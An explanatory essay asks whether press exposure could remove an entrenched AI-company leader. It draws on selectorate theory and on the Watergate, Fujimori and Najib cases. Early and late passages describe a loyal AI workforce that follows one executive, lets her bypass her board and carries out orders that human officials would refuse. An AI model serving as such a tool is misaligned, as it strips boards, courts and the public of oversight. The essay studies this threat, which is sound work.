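# Whether press exposure could stop an AI company leadership that had already entrenched itself

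## What an entrenched AI leadership is, and how a published story could remove it

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, and a small number of executives decide who may use them and for what. Journalists are one check on those executives. Exposure here means journalists publishing evidence of misconduct that a leadership wanted to keep secret. A leadership is entrenched when the people formally entitled to remove it cannot, or will not because they would lose too much by doing so. Political scientists and economists have long studied how exposure affects presidents and company chairmen. AI companies add a complication because their product could do some of the work that leaders have always needed other people to do.

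### From a leaked document to a dismissal

In a hypothetical case, an AI company keeps its strongest model in-house. An engineer notices that a few accounts, all belonging to the chief executive, have used it heavily for months with logging turned off. Saved files show that she has used the model to plan an ally's election campaign, draft messages tailored to individual voters, and search for embarrassing facts about the legislators who oversee her company. She has told the board that the model is still in safety testing and that nobody uses it. The engineer gives the files to a newspaper.

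Five things must happen before she loses her post for good, and different people control each of them.

1. A source speaks. The engineer has done this already, at the risk of a job, a shareholding and a lawsuit for breach of confidence.
2. An outlet publishes. Reporters have to confirm the files, an editor has to want the story, lawyers have to clear it and the owner has to leave them all alone.
3. People believe it. The company may answer that somebody forged the files, perhaps with AI. Colleagues who recognise the account names can judge that better than readers can, so it matters whether they talk.
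4. Someone with authority acts. The board can dismiss her, shareholders can replace the board, prosecutors can charge her and legislators can summon her. The newspaper can do none of this.
5. The action holds. A dismissed chief executive can sue, rally the staff, return with investors' help or leave an obedient deputy in her chair. Directors, staff, investors and judges have to keep refusing her.

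Each step depends on the one before it, so the chief executive would need to block only one to stop the sequence. Even if every step had a four-in-five chance of succeeding once the previous one had, the whole sequence would succeed only about one time in three.

### Three degrees of entrenchment

Legal entrenchment comes from controlling votes and board seats. Many founders, including Meta's, hold shares with extra votes under a dual-class structure, which gives them control without majority ownership. If the chief executive in the example has such shares, she can win a shareholder vote even if every outside investor opposes her, and directors who defy her can expect to lose their seats at the next election. The fourth step then depends on people outside the company, such as prosecutors and judges.

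An AI company's leader can be entrenched in practice without holding special shares. The directors are free to dismiss her, but they consider the consequences. Investors may have put money in because of her, senior researchers might leave with her, and a government that relies on the company's models may prefer the person it knows. All of them can believe a damaging story about her, think her unfit and still keep her. This protection depends on a guess about how badly the company would do without her, so it can disappear quickly once a credible successor appears.

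At the extreme, an entrenched leadership would have a loyal AI workforce, meaning AI systems that do the work of staff and follow one person or a small group. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could weaken human influence over institutions, notes that even totalitarian states need human agents to staff their security apparatus. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that sufficiently advanced AI could remove that need. In a company with such a workforce, the board might pass a valid resolution and have nobody to carry it out. There would also be few engineers left to notice strange accounts.

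### Why a small coalition protects a leader

All three degrees reduce the number of people whose cooperation the leader needs. Political scientists study that number in selectorate theory. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) define the selectorate (S) as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition (W) as the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The leader can spend on public goods, which benefit everybody, or on private goods, which she gives to chosen backers.

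They illustrate the choice with a leader who has $1,000. If she spent it all on a public good, it would be worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten backers, she can give them $100 each, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs a hundred, she can give them only $10 each, and they would rather have the public good. The example applies to scandal because misconduct that harms the public does little harm to ten backers who live on private rewards.

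Backers also have to consider what would happen to them under someone else. A challenger can promise them anything, but once in office he will choose his own favourites, and in the model a defector's chance of being among them is W/S. Where the leader needs ten people out of a thousand, that is one in a hundred. In the simplest case, with only private rewards and backers who value every dollar alike, the model's condition for keeping the coalition loyal reduces to

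m/R = (1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S)

Here R is the leader's total resources, m is the amount she must spend on her coalition, and δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that backers give to the next period's reward relative to this one's. If δ is 0.8, a leader who needs the support of half the selectorate must spend a third of her resources on her backers. A leader who needs only a twentieth of the selectorate must spend about a fifth of her resources, yet each of her backers gets roughly six times as much.

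The leader keeps the remainder, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues speculate that a leader can use such a reserve to compensate her supporters in a crisis. Incumbents never fall in their formal model, so the model cannot show how often a reserve would last through a scandal.

The theory carries over to companies fairly well. Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith write in *The Dictator's Handbook*, a popular account that Porter & Co. (2024) reprinted in part, that the chief executive of a listed company often has no more than 10 to 15 essential supporters, mostly directors and a few senior managers. They describe how Carly Fiorina, who became head of Hewlett-Packard in 1999, started with a board of 14 that she had not picked. The board had 11 members a year later and 10 in 2001. She also survived a proxy fight, a contest for shareholders' votes, against two sons of the founders.

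The board still removed her in 2005, when the shares were at about $20, down from $53 just before her appointment. The founders' families owned so much stock that they cared more about its price than about any favour she could do them. She fell because of poor performance, not a press scandal, but her removal shows that a small coalition is easy to satisfy only if its members want what the leader has to give.

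Senior researchers at an AI company may be hard to keep loyal for a different reason. In the model, backers who help a challenger risk losing their privileges. A chief scientist whom several rival laboratories would readily hire risks much less, and is therefore freer to act on conscience. The company needs such a person only while its research requires human scientists.

A story can also frighten the leader's backers. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) reworks the theory by letting the coalition be unsure whom its own leader favours. If members are unsure only about whom the challenger favours, they discount his offers and the leader can concede less. If they are equally unsure about her, she has to match his offers. In the example, the report that she used the model against legislators might not move her directors. The report that she lied to them about it is probably more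 dangerous to her, because it gives each director reason to doubt that their own place is safe.

### What a story threatens to take away

*The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (Dyck and Zingales, 2002) describes three ways press attention can affect managers. It can push politicians to change or enforce the law, because inaction would hurt their careers or shame them. It can change what shareholders and future employers think of a manager, and so affect the manager's future pay. It can also damage a manager's reputation among people who have no financial stake in the company.

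For the head of an AI company, these amount to political, investor and reputational pressure:

| Pressure | What she could lose | Why she might withstand it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputational | The respect of family, friends and peers; recruits and customers | She may not care, or may have admirers enough |
| Investor | Capital, the value of her shares, her post if investors have the votes | She may control the votes, or investors may fear the company's decline without her |
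| Political | Government contracts, freedom to operate, in a criminal case her liberty | Officials may need the company, or owe her something |

In 1992 the shareholder activist Robert Monks placed an advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* that named the directors of the retailer Sears and called them the company's "non-performing assets". Monks had won only 12 percent of the votes in the previous board election and had failed to get a seat. The directors adopted many of his proposals anyway, and Monks's partner told Dyck and Zingales that people at the directors' country club still laughed at them years later. Such embarrassment can influence even legally entrenched directors because it needs no votes, but it depends on the directors caring what their peers think of them.

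### Stopping the act without removing the leader

The Sears directors changed their policies under pressure but kept their seats. People can easily miss that distinction when they say that a story "worked".

Dyck and Zingales report a clearer case from South Korea, where the mobile company SK Telecom was passing profits to two firms that its chairman and his relatives owned almost entirely. Korean law gave outside investors few rights, and they could not even propose removing a director. A civic group publicised the dealings, the *Financial Times* took up the story, and a campaign for proxy votes followed in newspapers and on television and radio. In March 1998 the directors gave in to the group's requests. The campaign targeted the insider dealing and succeeded, although minority shareholders had no practical way to dismiss the people in charge.

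A leader would settle on such terms because she loses less by giving up one profitable abuse than by giving up her post, and the concession gives nervous backers a reason to stay. The chief executive in the example could apologise, hand control of the model's access logs to a committee and carry on. Whether that should satisfy the public depends on the committee. If its members are independent and can read the logs, the political use of the model may end. If she appoints them, the main change will be that she keeps fewer records.

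### Does publicity do the work, or do institutions?

There are two competing views of how exposure works. On the publicity view, publication itself puts pressure on a leader through shame, shared knowledge and deterrence. On the institutional view, publication only supplies information, and independent institutions remove the leader. These are bodies that have authority over the leader and whose members do not depend on her for their posts, income or safety.

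Sears is evidence that a published story can work through shame, and research on coups suggests that it could also work through shared knowledge. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview, Davidson summarises Naunihal Singh's argument in the book *Seizing Power* that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. A regime that many of them dislike can survive because each expects the others to defend it, and plotters seize radio stations to change that expectation. Similarly, five directors might each privately doubt a chief executive but assume that the other four are loyal. After a front-page story, each director knows that the others have read it, which could make raising the subject much safer.

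Deterrence is harder to observe, because when fear of press coverage keeps a leader from misbehaving, there is no misconduct to report. The California public pension fund CalPERS accidentally ran something close to an experiment. It used to press badly performing companies to reform by threatening to name them publicly. In 1991 it dropped the threat at the request of several chief executives, and only 2 of the 12 companies it approached that year reached acceptable agreements with it. It resumed publishing names in 1992. The threat clearly mattered, though it came from a large shareholder that could also start a proxy fight.

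GPSA's *Social Accountability and the Effectiveness of Sanctions* (2022) reviewed 35 cases in which citizens tried to hold officials to account. It found little empirical evidence that sanctions were the key to success, and it disputes the common belief that stronger sanctions are necessary. This partly supports the publicity view. However, of the five mechanisms of change in the review, only "naming and shaming" works without punishment, the threat of punishment or legal action.

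Supporters of the institutional view can also cite *The Journalism of Outrage* (Protess, Cook and colleagues, 1992), which found that American investigative journalists often work with policymakers to set the agenda for reform, though people tend to picture the two as enemies. In such cases, officials helped produce the story's effect from the start.

In *Social Accountability*, a study of Latin American democracies, Peruzzotti and Smulovitz (2006) accept part of each view. They argue that exposure damages reputations, which can hurt leaders politically even without a formal penalty. It also prompts bodies with "teeth", such as courts and congressional commissions, to act in many cases where they otherwise would not. But they argue that reputational damage threatens a leader's survival when that survival depends on broad support. An elected president needs the support of millions, while the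 chief executive in the example may need a dozen people, so on this reasoning bad publicity should hurt her far less unless it reaches someone with the power to penalize her.

The two views predict different things where a leader controls the institutions. If a story can remove a leader only through institutions, even a true and widely believed one should change nothing until some court, legislature or board is out of the leader's control. If publicity has its own force, backers should begin to desert before then. Some institutions have also known the facts and done nothing until they were published. Richard Grasso lost the chairmanship of the New York Stock Exchange in 2003 after the press exposed his pay. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, every director had voted for that pay, and many changed their position once it became public. They learned nothing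 new from the newspapers about a package they had approved, so information alone cannot explain the change. But Grasso did not own the exchange, and he had no block of votes he could use to replace the directors who turned against him.

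## Watergate: what the newspapers did and what the courts and Congress did, 1972 to 1974

Richard Nixon was far harder to remove than Grasso. Congress can remove an American president only if a majority of the House of Representatives impeaches, or charges, him and two-thirds of the Senate then convicts him. It had never removed a president. Nixon nevertheless resigned in August 1974, 26 months after men working for his re-election campaign organised a burglary. The dates suggest a more complicated story than the one many people remember, in which two reporters brought down a president. Officials usually had the evidence before the newspapers did, and the evidence that ended his presidency reached nobody outside his circle until a court ordered him to hand it over.

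### From the burglary to a landslide

On 17 June 1972 police arrested five men with surveillance equipment at the Democratic National Committee's offices in Washington's Watergate complex. The FBI had most of the basic facts within a week. The writer Edward Jay Epstein reviewed the coverage in an article carried by the University Daily Kansan (1973). He found that investigators traced the burglars' $100 bills to a Miami bank in five days, and that papers in the burglars' possession led them to E. Howard Hunt, a White House consultant. Alfred Baldwin, who ran the conspirators' listening post, gave prosecutors a detailed account of the operation.

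Reporters got much of this from the investigators. On 1 August the *Washington Post*, where Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein were covering the case, linked the burglars' money to a cheque from a Nixon fund-raiser. A Florida prosecutor said his office had already identified the cheque and explained its importance to Bernstein. Epstein considered the *Post*'s reporting on Donald Segretti the one notable exception. The FBI knew early on about Segretti, who had tried to sabotage the Democratic primaries, but prosecutors left him alone because he had no direct connection with the burglary. The *Post* tracked down his acquaintances and published what they knew.

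The paper also made a damaging mistake. On 25 October, less than two weeks before the presidential election, it reported that the campaign's treasurer had testified that Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, controlled a secret fund. The treasurer denied having said so, and the White House used his denial to discredit the whole story. About six months later, it became clear that Haldeman did control such a fund.

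Few newsrooms besides the *Washington Post* were pursuing Watergate. Feldstein (2004), a review of the evidence on the press's role, cites a count of about 200 *Post* articles on the scandal in the first six months, more than double the number in the *New York Times*, its nearest competitor. For months, fewer than 15 of Washington's roughly 430 reporters worked exclusively on Watergate. In October a House committee tried to issue subpoenas (orders to testify or hand over evidence) but failed because several Democrats would not support the move.

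Nixon won 49 of the 50 states in November 1972 (*How Richard Nixon Lost the Battle for Public Opinion*, The New Republic). By then sources had talked to the *Post* and it had published its main early stories, but most voters either did not believe the charges or did not think them serious.

### A judge, a Senate committee and a recording system

The burglars and two accomplices went on trial in January 1973. That month Seymour Hersh of the *New York Times* reported that someone was paying the burglars to keep quiet, which Woodward and Bernstein had missed. Campbell (2012), a media historian, calls Hersh's report a pivotal disclosure and quotes John Dean, Nixon's counsel at the time, who later wrote in his memoir that the story "hit home!"

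Five of the defendants pleaded guilty and a jury convicted the other two. The judge, John Sirica, made clear that he did not think the whole truth had come out, and he urged the men awaiting sentence to cooperate with a planned Senate inquiry. One of them, James McCord, began to talk. McCord had only second-hand knowledge of what senior people had done, but Dean then went to the prosecutors with a first-hand account of the cover-up. The judge's power over sentences had produced a witness after months of reporting had failed to do so.

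The Senate had voted 77 to 0 in February to set up its committee, a margin Hersh recalls in Literary Hub's *If Watergate Happened Now, It Would Stay a Secret*. According to the U.S. Senate's *Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities*, the committee had four Democrats, three Republicans and the power to compel witnesses. Nixon at first refused to let his aides testify, but gave way after the chairman, Sam Ervin, threatened to have them arrested. In the televised hearings that followed, Dean testified that the president had approved plans for the cover-up. Another former aide, Alexander Butterfield, then revealed that a voice-activated system had been recording Nixon's conversations.

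### Why only a court could obtain the tapes

Until Butterfield spoke, the case against Nixon himself rested largely on Dean's word against the president's. Stanley Kutler, a leading historian of the scandal, said in a talk, "Absent the tapes, Nixon walks" (quoted in Campbell, 2019, *Impeachment hearings prompt media references to heroic-journalist myth of Watergate*).

Reporters could not compel anyone to produce the recordings, and a leak was unlikely because Nixon had taken personal custody of them. The Senate committee subpoenaed the tapes, and Nixon refused to hand them over. The committee then sued, as its Republican vice chairman, Howard Baker, had proposed, but the court dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction.

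Archibald Cox, who had become special prosecutor in May 1973, had a better claim because he was acting for a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges. He issued his own subpoena on 23 July. Nixon refused that too, and on 29 August Judge Sirica ordered Nixon to give him the tapes for private inspection. An appeals court largely upheld the order.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court's opinion in *Nixon v. Sirica* (1973) explains how Cox could make such a detailed case for obtaining recordings he had never heard. Once Nixon let his aides testify, they described particular conversations under oath to the Senate committee and contradicted one another. Cox could therefore name the meetings whose recordings he wanted and argue that the tapes would show who had committed perjury. The senators lost their own suit, but their hearings gave Cox the grounds he needed to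 win his. The judges called this a combination of events "unlikely soon, if ever, to recur".

### The attempt to get rid of the prosecutor

Nixon responded on 19 October 1973 by offering summaries of the conversations and ordering Cox to stop seeking the recordings. Cox refused. The next day Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss him. Richardson resigned rather than do it, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his post. Robert Bork, next in line, carried out the order and, according to American Heritage, also abolished Cox's office. Newspapers called the episode the Saturday Night Massacre.

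If firing the special prosecutor had worked, Nixon would have kept the tapes without winning in court. It failed partly because he needed other people to carry out the firing. Two senior officials gave up their jobs in a single evening rather than do it, which showed the public that something was badly wrong before anyone had heard a recording. Retro Report replays an NBC broadcast from two days later, which reported that more than 50,000 telegrams had reached Congress, most of them demanding impeachment. Members began introducing impeachment resolutions.

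Much of the legal process also survived Cox's dismissal. The grand jury belonged to the court, and Sirica's order remained in force. Nixon had to accept a replacement, Leon Jaworski, under stricter rules that barred him from removing Jaworski without the consensus of eight congressional leaders, four from each party. News coverage must have helped, since people would not have sent so many telegrams without hearing the news quickly. But the outrage mattered because it reached a Congress that could impeach Nixon, and because he could not dismiss the judge.

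### The Supreme Court and the resignation

On 1 March 1974 the grand jury indicted seven of Nixon's former aides and campaign officials and named the president as a co-conspirator without charging him. Jaworski subpoenaed more tapes for their trial. On 30 April Nixon tried to satisfy all the demands for tapes by releasing edited transcripts of 43 conversations, which included parts of only 20 of the conversations Jaworski wanted.

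The dispute reached the Supreme Court in July. In *U.S. v. Nixon*, Chief Justice Burger (1974) wrote for the Court that Jaworski had to show that the tapes were relevant and admissible as evidence, and that he was asking for specific items. Jaworski could identify the dates and the people present because the White House had already given him its daily logs. Burger also noted that the material was "not available from any other source".

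Nixon's lawyers argued that a dispute between a president and a prosecutor was an internal matter for the executive branch. Burger answered that the rules protecting Jaworski had the force of law while they remained in effect, and he cited the clause about the eight congressional leaders. That clause existed only because Nixon had dismissed Cox, so the attempt to disable the office had strengthened its position in court. The lawyers also claimed an absolute right to keep presidential conversations secret. The Court accepted that presidents need confidentiality, but held that a general claim to it must yield to a specific need for evidence in a criminal trial. It treated military and diplomatic secrets separately.

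The Supreme Court ruled against Nixon by 8 to 0 on 24 July, and he had appointed three of the eight justices, according to *Presidents and the Law*. The White House said within eight hours that it would comply with the ruling, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *United States v. Nixon*. In late July the House Judiciary Committee approved articles of impeachment. The Senate's own history describes the committee as acting on the newly released recordings, but Nixon did not publish the worst transcripts until 5 August, so the committee had found enough evidence to approve the articles without them.

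On one tape, recorded six days after the burglary, Nixon agreed to a plan to steer the FBI away from its investigation. Republicans who had defended him then withdrew their support. He announced his resignation on 8 August and left office the next day.

### When opinion moved

*How the Watergate crisis eroded public support for Richard Nixon* (Kohut, 2014) compiles Gallup's figures for the whole period. Gallup's *Nixon's Image Remains Negative 25 Years After Watergate* gives his final approval rating.

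| Date | What had just happened | Gallup's finding |
|---|---|---|
| January 1973 | Re-election, after the early *Post* stories | 68% approved of Nixon |
| April 1973 | Senior aides were resigning | 48% approved |
| June 1973 | Senate hearings had begun | 19% wanted him out of office |
| August 1973 | Dean and Butterfield had testified | 31% approved |
| November 1973 | Cox's dismissal | 38% wanted him out |
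| June 1974 | Indictments and edited transcripts | 44% wanted him out |
| Early August 1974 | Supreme Court ruling and committee vote | 57% wanted him out; 24% approved |

Nixon lost more than half his support in the first seven months of 1973, though inflation accounted for some of that. That summer, 71 percent thought him guilty of something, yet only about a quarter wanted him impeached and forced to resign. A poll that Time reported that year helps to explain why. In it, 55 percent still considered him the best man for the office, and 65 percent feared that impeachment would "tear the country apart". Only a quarter would have been satisfied with his vice president, Spiro Agnew, as a replacement, and Agnew was himself under investigation. Like voters, the directors of a company may keep a leader they distrust because they fear what would follow.

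Support for removing Nixon doubled between June and November 1973, a period that included Cox's dismissal, and it passed 50 percent only after the Judiciary Committee had voted. Murray (2017), in *Public Opinion on Impeachment*, concludes that the public was influenced by congressional leaders as much as by the news. The public probably influenced those leaders too. Jack Nelson, who covered the scandal for the *Los Angeles Times*, told Feldstein that the Democrats would never have gone after Nixon without public support, and credited the press with producing that support.

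### How much did the press matter?

In a 1974 essay, whose last paragraphs *Watergate Journalism* (2017) reprints, Epstein concluded that "agencies of government itself" had exposed Watergate. He argued that prosecutors had an airtight case against the burglars and their handlers by the end of the summer of 1972, and that reporters merely leaked parts of it early. Kutler agreed that the newspapers mostly repeated what investigators already knew. He thought Nixon would have fallen even with a timid press, because independent courts and a Democratic Congress were determined to find the truth. Campbell considers Woodward and Bernstein's contribution modest and certainly not decisive, because they missed both the hush money and the tapes.

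The airtight case that Epstein cites covered only seven men, which weakens his argument. If officials had stopped there, Nixon would have served out his term. Kutler's account of a determined Congress also fits 1972 poorly, since that House committee could not even agree to issue subpoenas. We still need to explain why officials went further in 1973, and the press has a stronger claim to credit for that.

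Bernstein told Feldstein that the coverage played "a very big role" in showing that the burglary was part of something larger. Woodward said that Ervin had telephoned him with questions, and that Sirica had told him the *Post*'s stories made him tougher on the conspirators. Woodward is an interested witness, and Ervin and Sirica were both dead by the time Feldstein wrote. Dean had been on the other side and had less reason to flatter the paper. He thought it did "just enough to keep the story alive" and gave legitimacy to the officials investigating the scandal. He also believed the Senate hearings and the prosecutors would not have gone as far without the attention they were getting.

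Seymour Glanzer, one of the three original prosecutors, dismissed all this and said that Woodward and Bernstein "followed in our wake". But Holland (2012), in *Watergate Reconsidered*, argues that the coverage protected Glanzer and his colleagues. With the case constantly in the news, nobody at the Justice Department dared to question them, even when they subpoenaed the president's closest advisers. Feldstein suggests that such effects are hard to document because an investigator who admits that a newspaper story prompted him to act also admits that he was not doing his job before.

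Publicity about Watergate also came from outside the press. Schudson (1992), in *A Study in Mythology*, notes that Nixon's opponent, George McGovern, talked about Watergate throughout his campaign, and that a Democratic lawsuit and a congressional audit forced further disclosures. Schudson examines the belief that two young reporters brought down a president and finds that for months only one newspaper was pursuing the story. Its publisher, Katharine Graham, asked her editor why, if the story was so good, no one else was chasing it. The reporters also depended on officials who risked their careers to talk to them. Schudson thinks the myth lasts because it lets journalists see themselves as a brave, independent force and lets politicians complain that an irresponsible press is besieging them.

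Woodward told Feldstein, "To say that the press brought down Nixon, that's horseshit," but added that the press always plays some role, even by being passive.

Woodward's most famous source, Mark Felt, may have acted more out of ambition than courage. Felt was the FBI's second-in-command, and he leaked to both Woodward and *Time*. Holland argues that he did it to discredit the bureau's acting director and get the job himself. Felt needed Nixon to stay in office, since only the president could appoint him. Epstein had already suspected a similar motive in 1974, when he wrote that events might have gone differently if Nixon had read the FBI's signals and promoted one of its own executives. A leader who better understood which of his officials felt cheated might have stopped the leaks with one appointment.

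Press coverage probably mattered most between June 1972 and February 1973, while officials could still have let the matter end with the burglars. After that, the decisive evidence came from sworn testimony and from tape recordings made in the president's office.

### What Nixon faced that an AI executive might not

The Democrats controlled both houses of Congress and had a strong political incentive to investigate a Republican president. A company's board has no opposition party with a similar incentive. Legislators can investigate an AI company from outside, but they may have less to gain than the Democrats did in 1973, and some may want the company's help.

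An AI executive in a democracy could well face judges as independent as those who ruled against Nixon, but judges need a suitable case. Cox and Jaworski got the tapes because they were pursuing crimes, while the Senate committee, which was not prosecuting anyone, lost in court. An executive who secretly used a model to influence politics might do great harm without clearly breaking any criminal law, and then no prosecutor could demand the company's files. If the company also worked for the military, officials might argue that its records contained the kind of secrets that the Supreme Court had suggested might be protected.

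Nixon also recorded the evidence against himself and kept the tapes. The chief executive in the earlier example had turned logging off, and a court cannot compel her to produce records that do not exist. AI systems can keep far more complete records than an office tape recorder, so investigators might one day have better evidence than Jaworski did, provided someone other than the executive decides what the systems record. They would also need time. Watergate took more than two years, which is a long time given how quickly AI develops.

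Republicans in Congress eventually abandoned Nixon. They answered to their own voters and could keep their seats after he left. An AI company's directors and senior staff would have no voters to fear, and they might expect to lose a fortune if its leader left. Nixon also had to ask three men before one agreed to dismiss Cox. An executive who could give such an order to an AI system might need to ask only once, and nobody's resignation would alert the public.

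## Peru and Malaysia: two exposed leaders who controlled the institutions meant to check them

Nixon could not dismiss the judge who wanted his tapes, and his opponents ran Congress. Alberto Fujimori, president of Peru from 1990 to 2000, and Najib Razak, prime minister of Malaysia from 2009 to 2018, had far more control over the people meant to check them. Fujimori's government fell about ten weeks after a small cable channel showed his chief adviser bribing a congressman. Najib stayed in office for almost three years after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of millions of dollars had gone into his bank accounts.

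### How Montesinos bought Peru's institutions

In 1992 Fujimori closed Congress and dismissed judges and prosecutors in large numbers. Foreign governments objected, so he brought back elections and a legislature, but he did not intend either to restrain him. Catherine Conaghan's *The Permanent Coup* (2005) describes how his majority in Congress then took apart the checks and balances in its own constitution. The Congreso de la República's *Memoria del Período Anual de Sesiones 2000*, a chronicle written from the opposition's side, lists 169 requests for investigations that Fujimori's legislators rejected between 1993 and 2000. Seven concerned alleged links between drug traffickers and his adviser, Vladimiro Montesinos.

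Montesinos ran the national intelligence service. The army had discharged him years earlier on charges of selling secrets to the United States, and he then worked as a lawyer for drug dealers. He demanded receipts for his bribes, made some recipients sign contracts and filmed many of the payments. The films incriminated the recipients as well as him. They also protected him from Fujimori, who could not safely dismiss him while he held them.

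The economists McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records to work out what Montesinos paid between 1998 and 2000.

| Whom he bribed | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | $250,000 for all judges |
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Owners of the main television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million |

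The total for judges is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido had no figures for 26 of them.

Montesinos could control Congress and the courts without bribing everyone in them. Fujimori's alliance won 52 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, and twelve opposition members then switched sides, which gave it a majority of 64. Montesinos paid five others to stay in their own parties as informants. By 1997 the government had given 73 percent of judges provisional status, so it could dismiss them. Three votes out of five were enough to win a case in the Supreme Court.

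Montesinos's contract with the television station Channel 2 gave him control of its news for $500,000 a month. He could review each day's bulletins in advance, and the channel needed his written approval to broadcast anything political. He paid at the start of the month and took a letter of credit from the channel for the same sum, which he destroyed once the channel had done its part. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1 percent a day. No court was likely to enforce such a contract, so he designed it to give both sides a reason to keep to it. This is an example of media capture, which means controlling news outlets through ownership, advertising, licences or bribes, without open censorship. Hungary's government later captured much of the press, mainly through friendly owners.

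### What the price of television shows

McMillan and Zoido infer from the size of the bribes that television was the strongest check on Fujimori. Montesinos needed only a majority of legislators or judges, so he could turn to someone else if one of them asked for too much. But he needed every widely watched channel, because a single free one could broadcast what the others left out. Each owner could therefore hold out for more money.

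They also argue that television matters because it reaches citizens, who are the ultimate check on a government. This applies the shared-knowledge argument about coups to a whole country. Protest is safer once viewers know that millions of others have seen the same broadcast.

They write the value of control to Montesinos as V(M, J). M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he does not, and J does the same for the judiciary. Their claim is that

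V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0 and V(0, 1) = 0

So controlling the courts helps a leader only if they also control the media, which helps even on its own.

A simpler explanation is that television owners were too rich to be interested in a few thousand dollars. McMillan and Zoido accept part of this but point out that the channels were deep in debt, which should have made their owners cheaper to bribe.

The prices have a more serious weakness as evidence, because they cover only what Montesinos bought with cash. He also controlled military promotions, and by 2000 his appointees held all 17 of the top posts, 13 of them filled by his classmates from the military academy. Because he rewarded the generals with promotions, the army's absence from the price list does not show that it was unimportant.

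The courts also helped Montesinos capture television. Channel 2's majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, refused a $19 million bribe, and in 1997 the channel reported on torture by intelligence agents and on Montesinos's income. The government took away Ivcher's citizenship, which he needed to own a channel, and a compliant judge gave control to friendlier shareholders. Without control of any judges, Montesinos might have had to leave the country's second-largest channel alone. The media would have been much harder to capture without the courts, though the claim that the courts were worth nothing to him without the media also seems reasonable.

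### The video and the collapse

Montesinos never bribed Canal N, a cable news channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. It belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper that one family had controlled since 1898. He may have thought the channel harmless, or known that its owners would refuse.

According to McMillan and Zoido, Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took a videotape from his office, and two opposition congressmen obtained it. The tape showed him handing $15,000 to Alberto Kouri, one of the twelve legislators who had switched sides. One of the congressmen played it at a Lima hotel on 14 September 2000, and Canal N broadcast it that day, as the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Attacks on the Press 2000* (2001) records.

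Canal N kept repeating the video, and activists set up large screens in the streets for people without cable. Montesinos, the head of the secret police, ordered the other channels to play the story down and warned their owners, "If I am screwed, then so are all of you." The channels began showing the video anyway, perhaps because too many people already knew about it. Kouri said on television that the money was a personal loan from Montesinos.

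Until then Fujimori had refused to dismiss Montesinos, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fujimori to end his iron rule*. When he now threatened to do so, Montesinos replied that he could "set the prairie on fire" with his other tapes. On 16 September, two days after the broadcast, Fujimori announced that he would close the intelligence service and call early elections in which he would not run.

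Fujimori then lost his majority in Congress. In late July his candidates for its leadership had won by 70 votes to 46. *Lecciones del final del fujimorismo* (Marcus-Delgado and Tanaka, 2001) attributes that result partly to bribery and partly to the weakness of the new opposition parties. On 12 October the opposition tried to censure the president of Congress, Martha Hildebrandt, and lost by only 60 to 56. Members voted in secret, although Fujimori's side had asked for a roll call that would have identified any defectors.

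On 13 November a second attempt to remove Hildebrandt succeeded by 64 to 51. The Los Angeles Times' *Fujimori Ally Ousted From Post* reported the opposition's complaint that she was blocking investigations of Montesinos, who was in hiding. Three days later Congress chose an opposition member, Valentín Paniagua, to replace her. By then even Fujimori's prime minister and economy minister were conceding that he might have to go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Peru's Congress Elects Anti-Fujimori Leader*.

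Fujimori, who was travelling in Asia, resigned by fax from Tokyo on 19 November. Congress rejected the resignation and on 21 November removed him for moral incapacity, by 62 votes to 9. Paniagua became president the next day.

### What brought Fujimori down

The video set off the collapse, but Fujimori had already weakened. The economy had grown by only 1.2 percent a year since 1998. In April 2000 he officially won 49.87 percent of the vote, just short of an outright victory, in an election full of irregularities. His opponent, Alejandro Toledo, withdrew from the second round and led large protests in July. McMillan and Zoido think the rigged election energised the opposition, which made the video more dangerous.

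But Fujimori had largely survived the election dispute before anyone saw the video. Tanaka argues that Fujimori had overcome the main obstacles by the end of July. He had his majority in Congress, foreign governments had agreed to work with him, and the protesters could not stop production or essential services. Marcus-Delgado puts Fujimori's approval after the election at more than 50 percent, though many supporters were resigned to him and no longer enthusiastic.

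She gives more weight to the United States, which had long treated Montesinos as an ally. In August he announced that his agents had uncovered a gang smuggling weapons to Colombian guerrillas. A week later it emerged that Peruvian military officials had bought the weapons, which badly damaged his relations with American intelligence. Some observers suspected that Washington had arranged his departure, or even the leak of the video, but there is no proof of either. In October, when Fujimori had already promised to leave, the US Congress threatened to suspend about $125 million in aid unless Peru made progress towards fair elections. American pressure probably made Fujimori less willing to fight, but it cannot alone have turned his supporters against him, since much of it had been in place for months.

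The army's part is harder to judge. The generals owed their positions to Montesinos, but they did not seize power to save him. Apart from one small mutiny in October, they did not act against Fujimori either. After the two men fell out, an officer could not be loyal to both, and waiting must have seemed safer than choosing a side.

*The Fall of the Alberto Fujimori Government* (Santander Joo and Domínguez Avila, 2019) argues that the regime's own electoral and institutional rules contributed to its end. Fujimori kept a Congress because foreign governments insisted on one. He controlled its members, but it still had the legal power to remove him. When enough members changed sides, the opposition did not need to create a new institution or persuade the army to act.

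Exposure therefore worked in Peru mainly by splitting Fujimori's supporters. Most Peruvians had long suspected corruption, and the opposition had wanted him out for years. Eighteen more legislators voted to censure Hildebrandt in November than had voted for the opposition's list in July, and that shift decided who ran Congress.

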